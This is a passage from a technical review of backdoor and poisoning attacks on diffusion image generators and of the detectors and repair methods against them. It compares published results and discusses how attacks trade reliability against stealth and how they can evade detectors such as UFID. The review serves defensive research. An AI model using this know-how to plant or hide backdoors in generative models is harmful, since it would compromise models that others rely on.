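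Attacks are also hard to compare at a poisoning rate of 5% and 50 epochs of training. Chou and colleagues report two results for the hat at that setting, with errors of 0.158 and 0.074. Small differences between runs affect the error a lot when the model has only partly learned the backdoor.

### The benchmark's replication

Lin and colleagues repeated the sweep on CIFAR-10 for three attacks, with a picture of a cat as the target:

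| Poison rate | BadDiffusion: error | FID | VillanDiffusion: error | FID | TrojDiff: error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 18.21 | 0.03 | 13.50 | 0.07 | 19.71 |
| 30% | <0.0001 | 18.46 | <0.0001 | 13.18 | 0.07 | 19.81 |
| 50% | <0.0001 | 19.27 | <0.0001 | 14.43 | 0.07 | 19.68 |
| 70% | <0.0001 | 20.95 | <0.0001 | 15.80 | 0.07 | 19.82 |
| 90% | <0.0001 | 26.54 | <0.0001 | 21.36 | 0.07 | 19.28 |

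They conclude that the poison rate significantly affects the clean images of BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion. Their curves have much the same shape as the earlier ones, although this conclusion seems to contradict the earlier results. BadDiffusion's FID rose by about 1 point between poison rates of 10% and 50%, and by about 7 points between 50% and 90%. For the grey box and hat, Chou and colleagues found increases of 1.4 and 8.8 points over the same ranges.

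The two studies differ more in the level of the scores, since BadDiffusion's FID at 10% was 18.21 in one and 8.81 in the other. Part of that gap may come from the measurement. In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same Google model and report an FID of 20.34 at a poison rate of zero, 5.5 points above Chou and colleagues' figure. The UIBDiffusion attack, with a shoe as the target, had an FID of 18.99 at 10%, 20.56 at 30% and 38.01 at 90%. Three teams therefore found little or no damage at low rates and a clear loss at the highest ones. Lin and colleagues give no score for the clean model, so their sweep can't show whether a little poisoning improves FID.

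TrojDiff's results hardly change with the poisoning rate. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because TrojDiff adds poisoned examples to the training set and leaves the clean ones in place. That could protect the clean images, but it doesn't explain why the target error also stays at 0.07. TrojDiff ran for about 23 hours at a poisoning rate of 10%, compared with 67 minutes for BadDiffusion, so it may already have learned as much as it could. Running BadDiffusion with poisoned examples added to the clean ones, instead of replacing them, would test the suggestion.

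The results on high-resolution faces are much harder to reconcile. Both teams used eyeglasses as the trigger, a cat as the target and a poison rate of 50%. Chou and colleagues got an error below 0.0001 and an FID of 7.51, better than the original model's 8.43. Lin and colleagues got an error of 0.26 and an FID of 57.43 for BadDiffusion, and an error of 0.35 and an FID of 40.55 for VillanDiffusion.

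Another training setting, such as the learning rate, seems a more likely cause than the number of epochs. Lin and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and Chou and colleagues for 100, and the benchmark paper suggests that more training might help. But the dataset has 30,000 faces, so the benchmark's model was trained on about 750,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats. The model of Chou and colleagues was trained on about 600,000 at a poisoning rate of 20%, and reached an error of 0.003. Han and colleagues also report complete success on faces after 50 epochs at 20%, although with a different trigger. An FID of 57 is also a sign that something had gone wrong with the training in general.

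### Tying the model to its clean original

In BadT2I, the attacker can adjust the loss weight directly. The loss that Zhai and colleagues use for a patch is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The first term trains the backdoor, and the second, the regularization term, is the comparison with a frozen clean copy on clean prompts.

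Plain poisoning trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples without the regularization term. In a comparison with the regularized method, both ran for 4,000 steps. With plain poisoning, FID first improved and then worsened as the poison rate increased. With regularization, FID changed little with $\lambda$ and was always better than with plain poisoning. The target error fell for both methods as the attacker increased the emphasis on the backdoor, and it was always lower with regularization.

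An attacker who switches from plain poisoning to regularization therefore improves both activation reliability and clean-image quality. Much of the damage to clean images under plain poisoning came from the training method, so that sweep alone does not show that a strong backdoor must damage them.

One likely reason is that plain training pulls the model towards its new training photographs, while regularization pulls it back towards the original model. That would explain the better FID but not the lower target error. The error may be lower because the regularized method trains on backdoor examples more often. If it computes both terms at every step, the model trains on the backdoor at every step even with $\lambda = 0.1$, whereas with a poison rate of 10%, only a tenth of the examples contain it. A fairer test would keep the number of backdoor examples equal and change only how the model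 trains on the clean examples.

### What a smaller or fainter trigger costs

Chou and colleagues varied the size of the trigger on the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10, apparently at a poison rate of 5%, since the errors for the standard size match that row of the main sweep. With the hat as the target, the error was 0.013 for an 18-by-18 grey box, 0.160 for the standard 14-by-14 box, and 0.233 for a 4-by-4 box, which is almost the same as with no backdoor. Shrinking the trigger therefore made the attack less reliable but had little effect on clean images, for which FID stayed between 7.8 and 8.5. The stop-sign trigger was less sensitive to size, with an error of 0.098 at the largest size and 0.166 at the smallest.

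Making the trigger invisible seems to worsen results much more in the benchmark's test with a fixed picture. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and compared InviBackdoor, whose trigger people can hardly see, with attacks that use visible triggers. InviBackdoor scored worst on both measures, with an error of 0.095 and an FID of 58.19, compared with 0.03 and 13.50 for VillanDiffusion.

Another result from the same paper suggests that the invisible trigger didn't cause the high FID. When Lin and colleagues applied Elijah, the backdoor-removal method, InviBackdoor's target error didn't change, but its FID fell by 39.26 points to about 18.9, close to BadDiffusion's 18.21. If the same backdoor can work at an FID of 18.9, most of the damage to the clean images was avoidable. The damage may come from how the benchmark trained this attack, which it tested at only one setting.

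Han and colleagues also found that a faint trigger can work well. Their trigger changes an image much less than earlier ones do (a distance of 1.80 between the clean and poisoned images, compared with 6.21). They report an ASR of 100% at a poison rate of 5%, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion. But in another of their tests, a different faint pattern had an ASR of only 43.75%, so faintness alone doesn't determine how well a trigger works.

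Some of these percentages may come from very few images. An ASR of 43.75% is exactly 7 out of 16, and 56% is close to 9 out of 16. Han and colleagues report using 10,000 images for FID, error and SSIM, but they don't include ASR in that list. If they measured ASR on 16 images, a result of 100% would be compatible with a true rate of about 81%. The SSIM is better evidence. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it was 0.98 for their attack and 0.69 for VillanDiffusion.

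Varying the trigger's strength revealed some trade-off. A stronger trigger needed fewer epochs and reached an ASR of 100% with only 2% of the data poisoned. But the paper reports that some of the target images were of poor quality, so its test for success must have been fairly lenient.

### Success at very low poison rates

Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, lowered the poison rate much further. Their attack largely follows VillanDiffusion's training procedure but uses a different trigger, which is also hard to see. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs with a hat as the target and compared three attacks:

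| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion ASR (%) | UIBDiffusion ASR (%) | TooBad ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| 5% | 38 | 16 | 98 |
| 10% | 96 | 74 | 99 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or 100 of the 50,000 photographs, TooBad's ASR was already 68.4%. The ASR at that rate varied little with the target, at 66% for a cat and 63% for a stop sign. At 1%, the model processed about 25,000 poisoned examples over the whole training run, and the average error for the hat was 0.010. BadDiffusion's grey-box backdoor had an error of 0.211 after the same number of poisoned examples. The number a backdoor needs therefore depends heavily on the trigger.

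The ASR of 68% also depends on the threshold Truong and Le chose for success. If the other 32% of images had been as far from the hat as the original model's output, the average error would have been at least 0.076. They report 0.033, so many of the failed images must have missed the threshold only narrowly.

Truong and Le found that TooBad also had the best FID. They compared five models per attack, at poison rates from 0.2% to 5%, and plotted FID against target error to show both goals together. But the other two attacks barely worked in that range. The comparison shows that TooBad can succeed without much damage to clean images, but it is weak evidence of how the attacks compare when all of them succeed.

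The researchers who proposed each new attack also ran the comparison that favours it, and results for the same attack differ between papers. At a poison rate of 5%, UIBDiffusion had an ASR of 100% in tests by Han and colleagues and 16% in tests by Truong and Le. The images themselves also differed, so a stricter definition of success can't explain the gap. With the same target and poison rate, the average error was about 0.002 in the first paper and 0.187 in the second. Truong and Le say that they followed the published settings, so the trigger's strength or the code may have differed. The results for VillanDiffusion were closer, at 56% and 38%.

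The errors don't always make the newer attack look better. On score-based models, a related family of generators, Han and colleagues report an ASR of 12% for UIBDiffusion at a poison rate of 50%, whereas Truong and Le measured 65%. The conflict between the goals also looks most severe on these models. Han and colleagues needed a rate of 98% to reach an ASR of 82%, and the FID rose from 24.2 to 73.3. Truong and Le report an ASR of 98% for TooBad at a rate of 50%, which suggests that a different trigger can greatly reduce the conflict here too. The benchmark by Lin and colleagues includes neither UIBDiffusion nor TooBad, so its results don't show which figures are right.

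A low poison rate helps an attacker more when someone else controls the training. Truong and Le argue that attackers can usually poison only a small fraction of the data. But in their scenario the attacker fine-tunes the model before publishing it, so a rate of 10% would be just as easy. Their attack also changes the training loss. An attacker who can only slip 100 pictures into another developer's dataset can't change the loss, so the 68% success rate doesn't apply to them.

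## Testing whether a backdoor can be detected

One detector can easily find a backdoor that another misses. Anyone who claims that an attack escapes inspection therefore needs to state which detector was used, what access it had and how often it raised false alarms. A black-box detector uses only the inputs and the finished images, while a white-box detector also uses the model's weights or internal activity. In the GAN experiments, a white-box search exposed several backdoors that a million samples had not revealed.

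Input-level detectors check one prompt or noise sample at a time, so they can catch a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. Model-level detectors assess the whole model and must do so without a triggered example.

### Why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of triggered inputs that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Suppose an online service receives 10,000 prompts, 20 of which contain a trigger, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It will flag 19 triggered prompts and 499 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, is below 4%. On a test set with equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, the same detector would have a precision of 95%.

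If a share $\pi$ of inputs are triggered, and $R$ and $F$ are the true and false positive rates, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.2% for half of the flags in the example to be correct. A test on 100 clean prompts can't establish a rate that low, because a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false positive rate of 3.7%.

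Most papers use balanced test sets and report one of two summary scores. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so it depends on the threshold and on the mix of triggered and clean prompts. The AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, and guessing gives 50%. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss nearly all triggered inputs at the threshold the user chooses.

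### Outputs that stay too similar

In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues describe a black-box detector based on how much the output changes when the input does. UFID makes several versions of the input, adding a little extra noise to a noise input or appending unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" to a prompt. It then generates an image from each version and measures how similar the images' embeddings are. An ordinary prompt should give varied images, while a trigger for a fixed image, such as a particular cat, should give nearly identical ones. UFID flags the input if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using a few clean samples.

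The theorem supporting UFID assumes that clean outputs are more varied than triggered ones before perturbation, and shows that a gap remains afterwards. It therefore doesn't cover backdoors whose triggered outputs are as varied as clean ones. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID is weaker against these backdoors, and they name BadT2I as an example.

The UFID paper tested its detection method on five attacks. The AUROC was 96% to 100% for the two with noise triggers, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff. For the three with text triggers, it was 94% to 96% for VillanDiffusion, 90% to 91% for the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, 87% for the version that changes the style, and 81% to 82% for a personalization attack.

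### Attention maps that become alike

In an ordinary prompt, each word's attention map reflects its meaning, so the map for "dog" differs from the map for "beach". In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a trigger can make the maps of the other words resemble its own. They suggest that the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce its own content.

T2IShield is a white-box detector with two versions. The simpler one, FTT, averages the maps $M^{(i)}$ of a prompt's $L$ tokens over the denoising steps and measures how far they lie from their mean $\bar M$:

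$$F_{\text{map}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert M^{(i)} - \bar M \rVert_F .$$

It flags the prompt if this value is below 2.5. The second version, CDA, uses a covariance matrix to describe how the maps vary together, then feeds it to a linear classifier trained on triggered and clean prompts.

Wang and colleagues fitted both versions on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts, then tested them on the same number of new ones, with eight triggers and different targets. F1 scores averaged 86.5% for FTT and 88.9% for CDA. The table shows the results by attack, along with UFID's results on a model trained on captioned faces. The last column is calculated from precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) as $F = R(1-P)/P$, which is correct only if each test used equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts.

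| Detector | Attack | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Implied false positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 92.5 | 97.8 | 8 |
| | VillanDiffusion | 66.1 | 95.8 | 49 |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 96.6 | 85.8 | 3 |
| | VillanDiffusion | 80.2 | 95.0 | 23 |
| UFID | VillanDiffusion | 92 | 95 | 8 |
| | Rickrolling, whole prompt | 87 | 84 | 13 |
| | Rickrolling, style | 82 | 81 | 18 |
| | Personalization | 76 | 72 | 23 |

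These false positive rates are all too high for a service where triggers are rare. At 49%, FTT would flag about half of all ordinary prompts.

FTT used the same threshold for both attacks, so the jump from 8% to 49% must come from the clean prompts or the model that processed them. The model seems the more likely cause. VillanDiffusion fine-tunes on face photographs, and this narrow training may make the attention maps of ordinary prompts more alike. If so, FTT would also raise many false alarms on harmless fine-tuned models. An evaluator can check this by running FTT on a model fine-tuned on the same photographs without a backdoor.

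### Triggers reconstructed from the noise

Elijah and TERD use the shift $g$ that a trigger such as BadDiffusion's adds to the starting noise. As Lin and colleagues describe it, Elijah searches for a trigger that keeps the distribution shifted throughout the denoising steps. It uses the result to decide whether the model has a backdoor, and then trains the model to stop responding to the trigger. TERD first estimates the trigger from random noise and refines the estimate over several denoising steps. It then measures how far the distribution implied by this trigger is from ordinary noise. TERD can test both models and individual inputs.

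In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, TERD correctly classified every triggered and clean noise input for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Guan and colleagues also report perfect scores for TERD on BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, and slightly lower scores for UFID, which doesn't need access to the model's weights.

Perfect scores are less surprising than they sound, because a defender who knows $g$ can separate triggered noise from clean noise almost perfectly unless the trigger is very faint. This follows from the bound that limited the attacker's two errors, which also describes the defender's best test. The difficult step is recovering $g$. The three attacks in the TERD evaluation used visible triggers, such as a grey box and a Hello Kitty picture, so the results don't show how well TERD recovers faint ones.

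### Whether reliable backdoors are easier to detect

Anyone who knows the target can detect a reliable backdoor. If the target appears in a share $a$ of triggered images and a share $b$ of clean ones, checking each image for the target gives a true positive rate of $a$ and a false positive rate of $b$. Detection is therefore perfect when the backdoor always works and never fires by accident. Someone who doesn't know the target has to rely on other patterns, such as images that barely change or attention maps that look alike.

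For a fixed-image backdoor, those regularities are hard to avoid. If the trigger produces the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt, the outputs will be similar and the other words will have little influence. This could explain why VillanDiffusion's attention maps became alike and EvilEdit's stayed distinct in the few examples shown by Lin and colleagues. They don't measure how often this pattern appears. The two attacks also differ in their triggers and in the weights they change, so the target may not be the only cause.

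Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, using five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They kept only the triggered prompts that CLIP and a second image-text model, BLIP, judged to have produced the target. Even after this filtering, the AUROC ranged from 53% to almost 100%. The table shows their results beside those of Li and colleagues, who tested the same two detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2026. The 2025 figures for T2IShield are for FTT.

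| Attack | T2IShield AUROC, 2025 (%) | T2IShield AUROC, 2026 (%) | UFID AUROC, 2025 (%) | UFID AUROC, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 100.0 | 86.1 | 98.3 | 61.7 |
| VillanDiffusion | 88.9 | – | 99.4 | – |
| IBA | 94.1 | – | 65.6 | – |
| BadT2I | 59.9 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 71.4 |
| EvilEdit | 57.1 | 85.8 | 53.1 | 62.2 |
| MasqLoRA | – | 81.9 | – | 68.2 |
| STEBA | – | 73.5 | – | 51.9 |

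In the 2025 results, both detectors did well on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion and poorly on EvilEdit and BadT2I. Differences in reliability can't explain this, because the failed triggers had been removed. A better explanation is how much of the scene each attack preserves. In the benchmark, the prompt-replacing version of Rickrolling lost nearly all of the scene, while EvilEdit and BadT2I kept most of it.

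A comparison in *BlackMirror* supports the same conclusion. T2IShield's precision was 88.6% on VillanDiffusion's fixed image but only 28.6% on BadT2I's patch, although the patch almost always appeared in the benchmark. A patch can appear very reliably without changing the rest of the image. The 28.6% figure may rest on very few flags, since two correct flags out of seven would give the reported 28.57%.

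The 2026 results don't fit the pattern. T2IShield did as well on EvilEdit as on Rickrolling, and UFID did worse on Rickrolling than on BadT2I. Li and colleagues may have used the version of Rickrolling that only changes the style, which would leave the images varied. But in Guan and colleagues' own test, UFID's AUROC on that version was 87%, far above the 61.7% in the 2026 results. The base models and triggers also differed between the studies. Running both detectors on the same saved images and attention maps would show whether the attacks or the implementations of the detectors caused the disagreement.

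Backdoors also differ in how much their outputs vary. TrojDiff can produce either one fixed picture or different pictures from a class, such as horses. On small images, UFID's AUROC was 100% for the fixed picture and 98% for a class. On faces, it was 100% and 96%. Pictures from one class can therefore look varied to a person and still be similar enough for UFID to detect the backdoor.

Together, these results support a link between unusually constant outputs and detection by methods that look for constancy, but not a general rule that more reliable backdoors are easier to detect.

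### How failed triggers affect the score

An unreliable backdoor can look stealthy simply because it often does nothing. Suppose only a share $a$ of triggered prompts activate the backdoor and the rest give the same scores as clean prompts. If the detector has an AUROC of $A$ on the prompts that worked, its AUROC on the whole test set is

$$a A + \frac{1-a}{2}.$$

BadT2I's object backdoor had an attack success rate of 40.3% in the benchmark. If the test included triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed, even a perfect detector of its effects would have an AUROC of only about 70%. This apparent stealth would not help the attacker, because those prompts produced ordinary images.

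Researchers can exclude the triggers that failed, as in the 2025 test, or report detection separately for triggers that worked and triggers that didn't. Separate reporting also shows whether a detector reacts to the trigger itself. A white-box method might flag a triggered prompt even though its image came out normal. That would be a false alarm for someone checking images but useful to someone looking for a compromised model.

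### Detectors that don't need identical images

BlackMirror checks for constancy at the level of individual objects. It compares the objects in the prompt with those in the image to find mismatches, such as an unrequested cat or a missing dog. Because a mismatch might be an ordinary mistake, BlackMirror removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates new images and checks whether the mismatch persists. For an unrequested object, the score is the average probability that a vision-language model assigns to the object being present in the new images.

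This score comes close to measuring reliability directly. If the trigger survives the editing, the score will be close to 1 when it produces a cat every time and around 0.4 when it produces one in 40% of the new images. The rest of the picture can vary without affecting the score, so more reliable backdoors should be easier for this detector to catch, even with attacks like EvilEdit, which preserve most of the scene.

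Other methods track changes during image generation. Dynamic attention analysis, proposed by Wang and colleagues in 2025, measures how quickly the attention of the end-of-prompt token changes. The change tends to be slower when a trigger is present. The method needs only the first few denoising steps, and its stronger version took about 0.4 seconds per prompt. UFID took 47 seconds because it generated 15 images per prompt. Dynamic attention analysis had an AUROC of 80.2% for EvilEdit and 97.5% for IBA, but only 61.3% for BadT2I.

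Li and colleagues trained their detector, NDDL, to model normal generation using only clean prompts. It summarizes the attention, the latent image and the predicted noise at each step, predicts how they should change next, and flags prompts for which the prediction is far off. On 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts for each of five attacks, its AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.2%. On BadT2I, the three kinds of information together gave an AUROC of 99.2%, but none gave more than 63% alone.

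NDDL sets its threshold at the clean prompts' mean score plus a chosen number of standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, three standard deviations would give a false positive rate of 0.13%. But each score is the maximum over several short stretches of the denoising process, and maxima often have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. A defender should therefore measure the false positive rate on clean prompts that weren't used to set the threshold.

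The pattern a detector relies on can reverse in newer generators. UFID relies on triggered images being less varied than clean ones. When Li and colleagues tested Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, UFID's AUROC was 40.1%, which is worse than guessing and implies that the triggered images were usually more varied. NDDL's AUROC was 92.7% in the same test.

### Fixing the false positive rate

*BadAction* (2026), a study of backdoors in interactive video generation, reports the operating point of the two detectors it tested, T2IShield and UFID. On 100 triggered and 100 clean samples, with a stated false positive rate of 5%, T2IShield detected 50% of the triggered samples and UFID detected 18%. Neither method was designed for video generation, so these results are weak evidence of how well they work on image generators.

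The reported precision shows that the two detectors weren't compared at quite the same false positive rate. UFID's precision of 78.3% is consistent with 18 correct flags and 5 false alarms. T2IShield's 98.0% is consistent with 50 correct flags and 1 false alarm, so its actual false positive rate in this sample was about 1%. T2IShield might have detected more of the triggered samples with a looser threshold.

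Recall at several false positive rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, would be more informative than a single F1 score. Measuring it at the 0.1% rate requires thousands of clean prompts. The threshold should also come from prompts not used in the final test, and ideally from models without the backdoor being tested.

### What happens after a detector raises the alarm

A defender who finds a trigger will usually want to remove it. In their benchmark, Lin and colleagues applied Elijah to four attacks that use a fixed picture of a cat as the target. A rise in target error means the triggered image differs more from that picture.

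| Attack | Target error before | Target error after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 | 18.21 | 18.57 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 | 13.50 | 15.03 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 | 19.71 | 31.36 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.19 | 18.93 |

Elijah removed BadDiffusion's backdoor with almost no loss of quality in its clean images. The smaller increases for VillanDiffusion and TrojDiff suggest that part of each backdoor survived, and TrojDiff's clean images became much worse. InviBackdoor's trigger kept working, although FID alone would have made it look like Elijah's greatest success.

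T2IShield also tries to remove the backdoor. It finds the trigger by repeatedly splitting the prompt in half and keeping the half that still gives a similar image, then edits the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. In their own test on 16 triggers, Wang and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate from 97% to 1% and raised the similarity between the model's images and normal ones from 0.52 to 0.85. A different editing method reduced the success rate to 20%, but the similarity was still only 0.53, so it had mostly replaced the attacker's picture with a corrupted one.

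The benchmark's results for this step are much worse. After T2IShield's repair, the attack success rate was zero for all five dog-to-cat attacks, but so were content preservation and accuracy on clean prompts. If these scores are right, the repaired models couldn't draw what any prompt asked for. A fault in the benchmark's repair or scoring seems more likely than a general failure of the method, since the original test produced normal-looking images. Either way, the zero attack success rates don't show that the defence is useful.

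### Testing against unfamiliar detectors

Existing detectors have low reported detection rates against some recent attacks. For the attack by Chen and colleagues, three detectors had rates as low as 2% to 25.8%. Such results show that the detectors failed as the researchers used them, but they don't show that the backdoor leaves no trace, especially if the researchers designed the attack with those detectors in mind.

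In the 2025 test by Wang and colleagues, FTT's F1 score for IBA, the attack designed to leave fewer internal traces, was 0.7% at the usual threshold, so it caught fewer than 1% of the triggered prompts. But its AUROC was 94.1%, which means the scores of triggered and clean prompts were still well separated. With a better threshold, the same detector could have caught most of the triggered prompts.

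Dynamic attention analysis separated them better still, but it had the advantage of being fitted to other IBA backdoors. For each attack, Wang and colleagues trained six backdoors, used four to fit their method and kept two for testing. They also ran a harder test, in which they trained the stronger version on Rickrolling alone. Its AUROC averaged 90.3% over the five attacks. It generalized less well when trained on EvilEdit, IBA or BadT2I.

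Guan and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how UFID works and tries to make the triggered outputs more varied. UFID's performance fell gradually as the variety increased, but the average error from the target rose above 0.15, at which point the images no longer resembled the target. This supports the idea that an attacker must give up reliability to escape UFID, but only when the target is a fixed picture, because any variation then counts as an error. If a backdoor turns dogs into cats, the triggered outputs can show many different cats and still be successful.

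A stronger evaluation would judge an attack with different detectors from those used to design it, including at least one that relies on a different pattern. For instance, an attack tuned to keep attention maps distinct should also be tested against BlackMirror, which doesn't use them. The evaluator should set a new threshold for each detector from clean prompts, since a threshold taken from another model can make the detector miss a signal that is still there. Researchers who propose detectors should likewise hold back whole attack methods until the final test, not just new triggers for a familiar attack, which may leave the same traces as the old ones.
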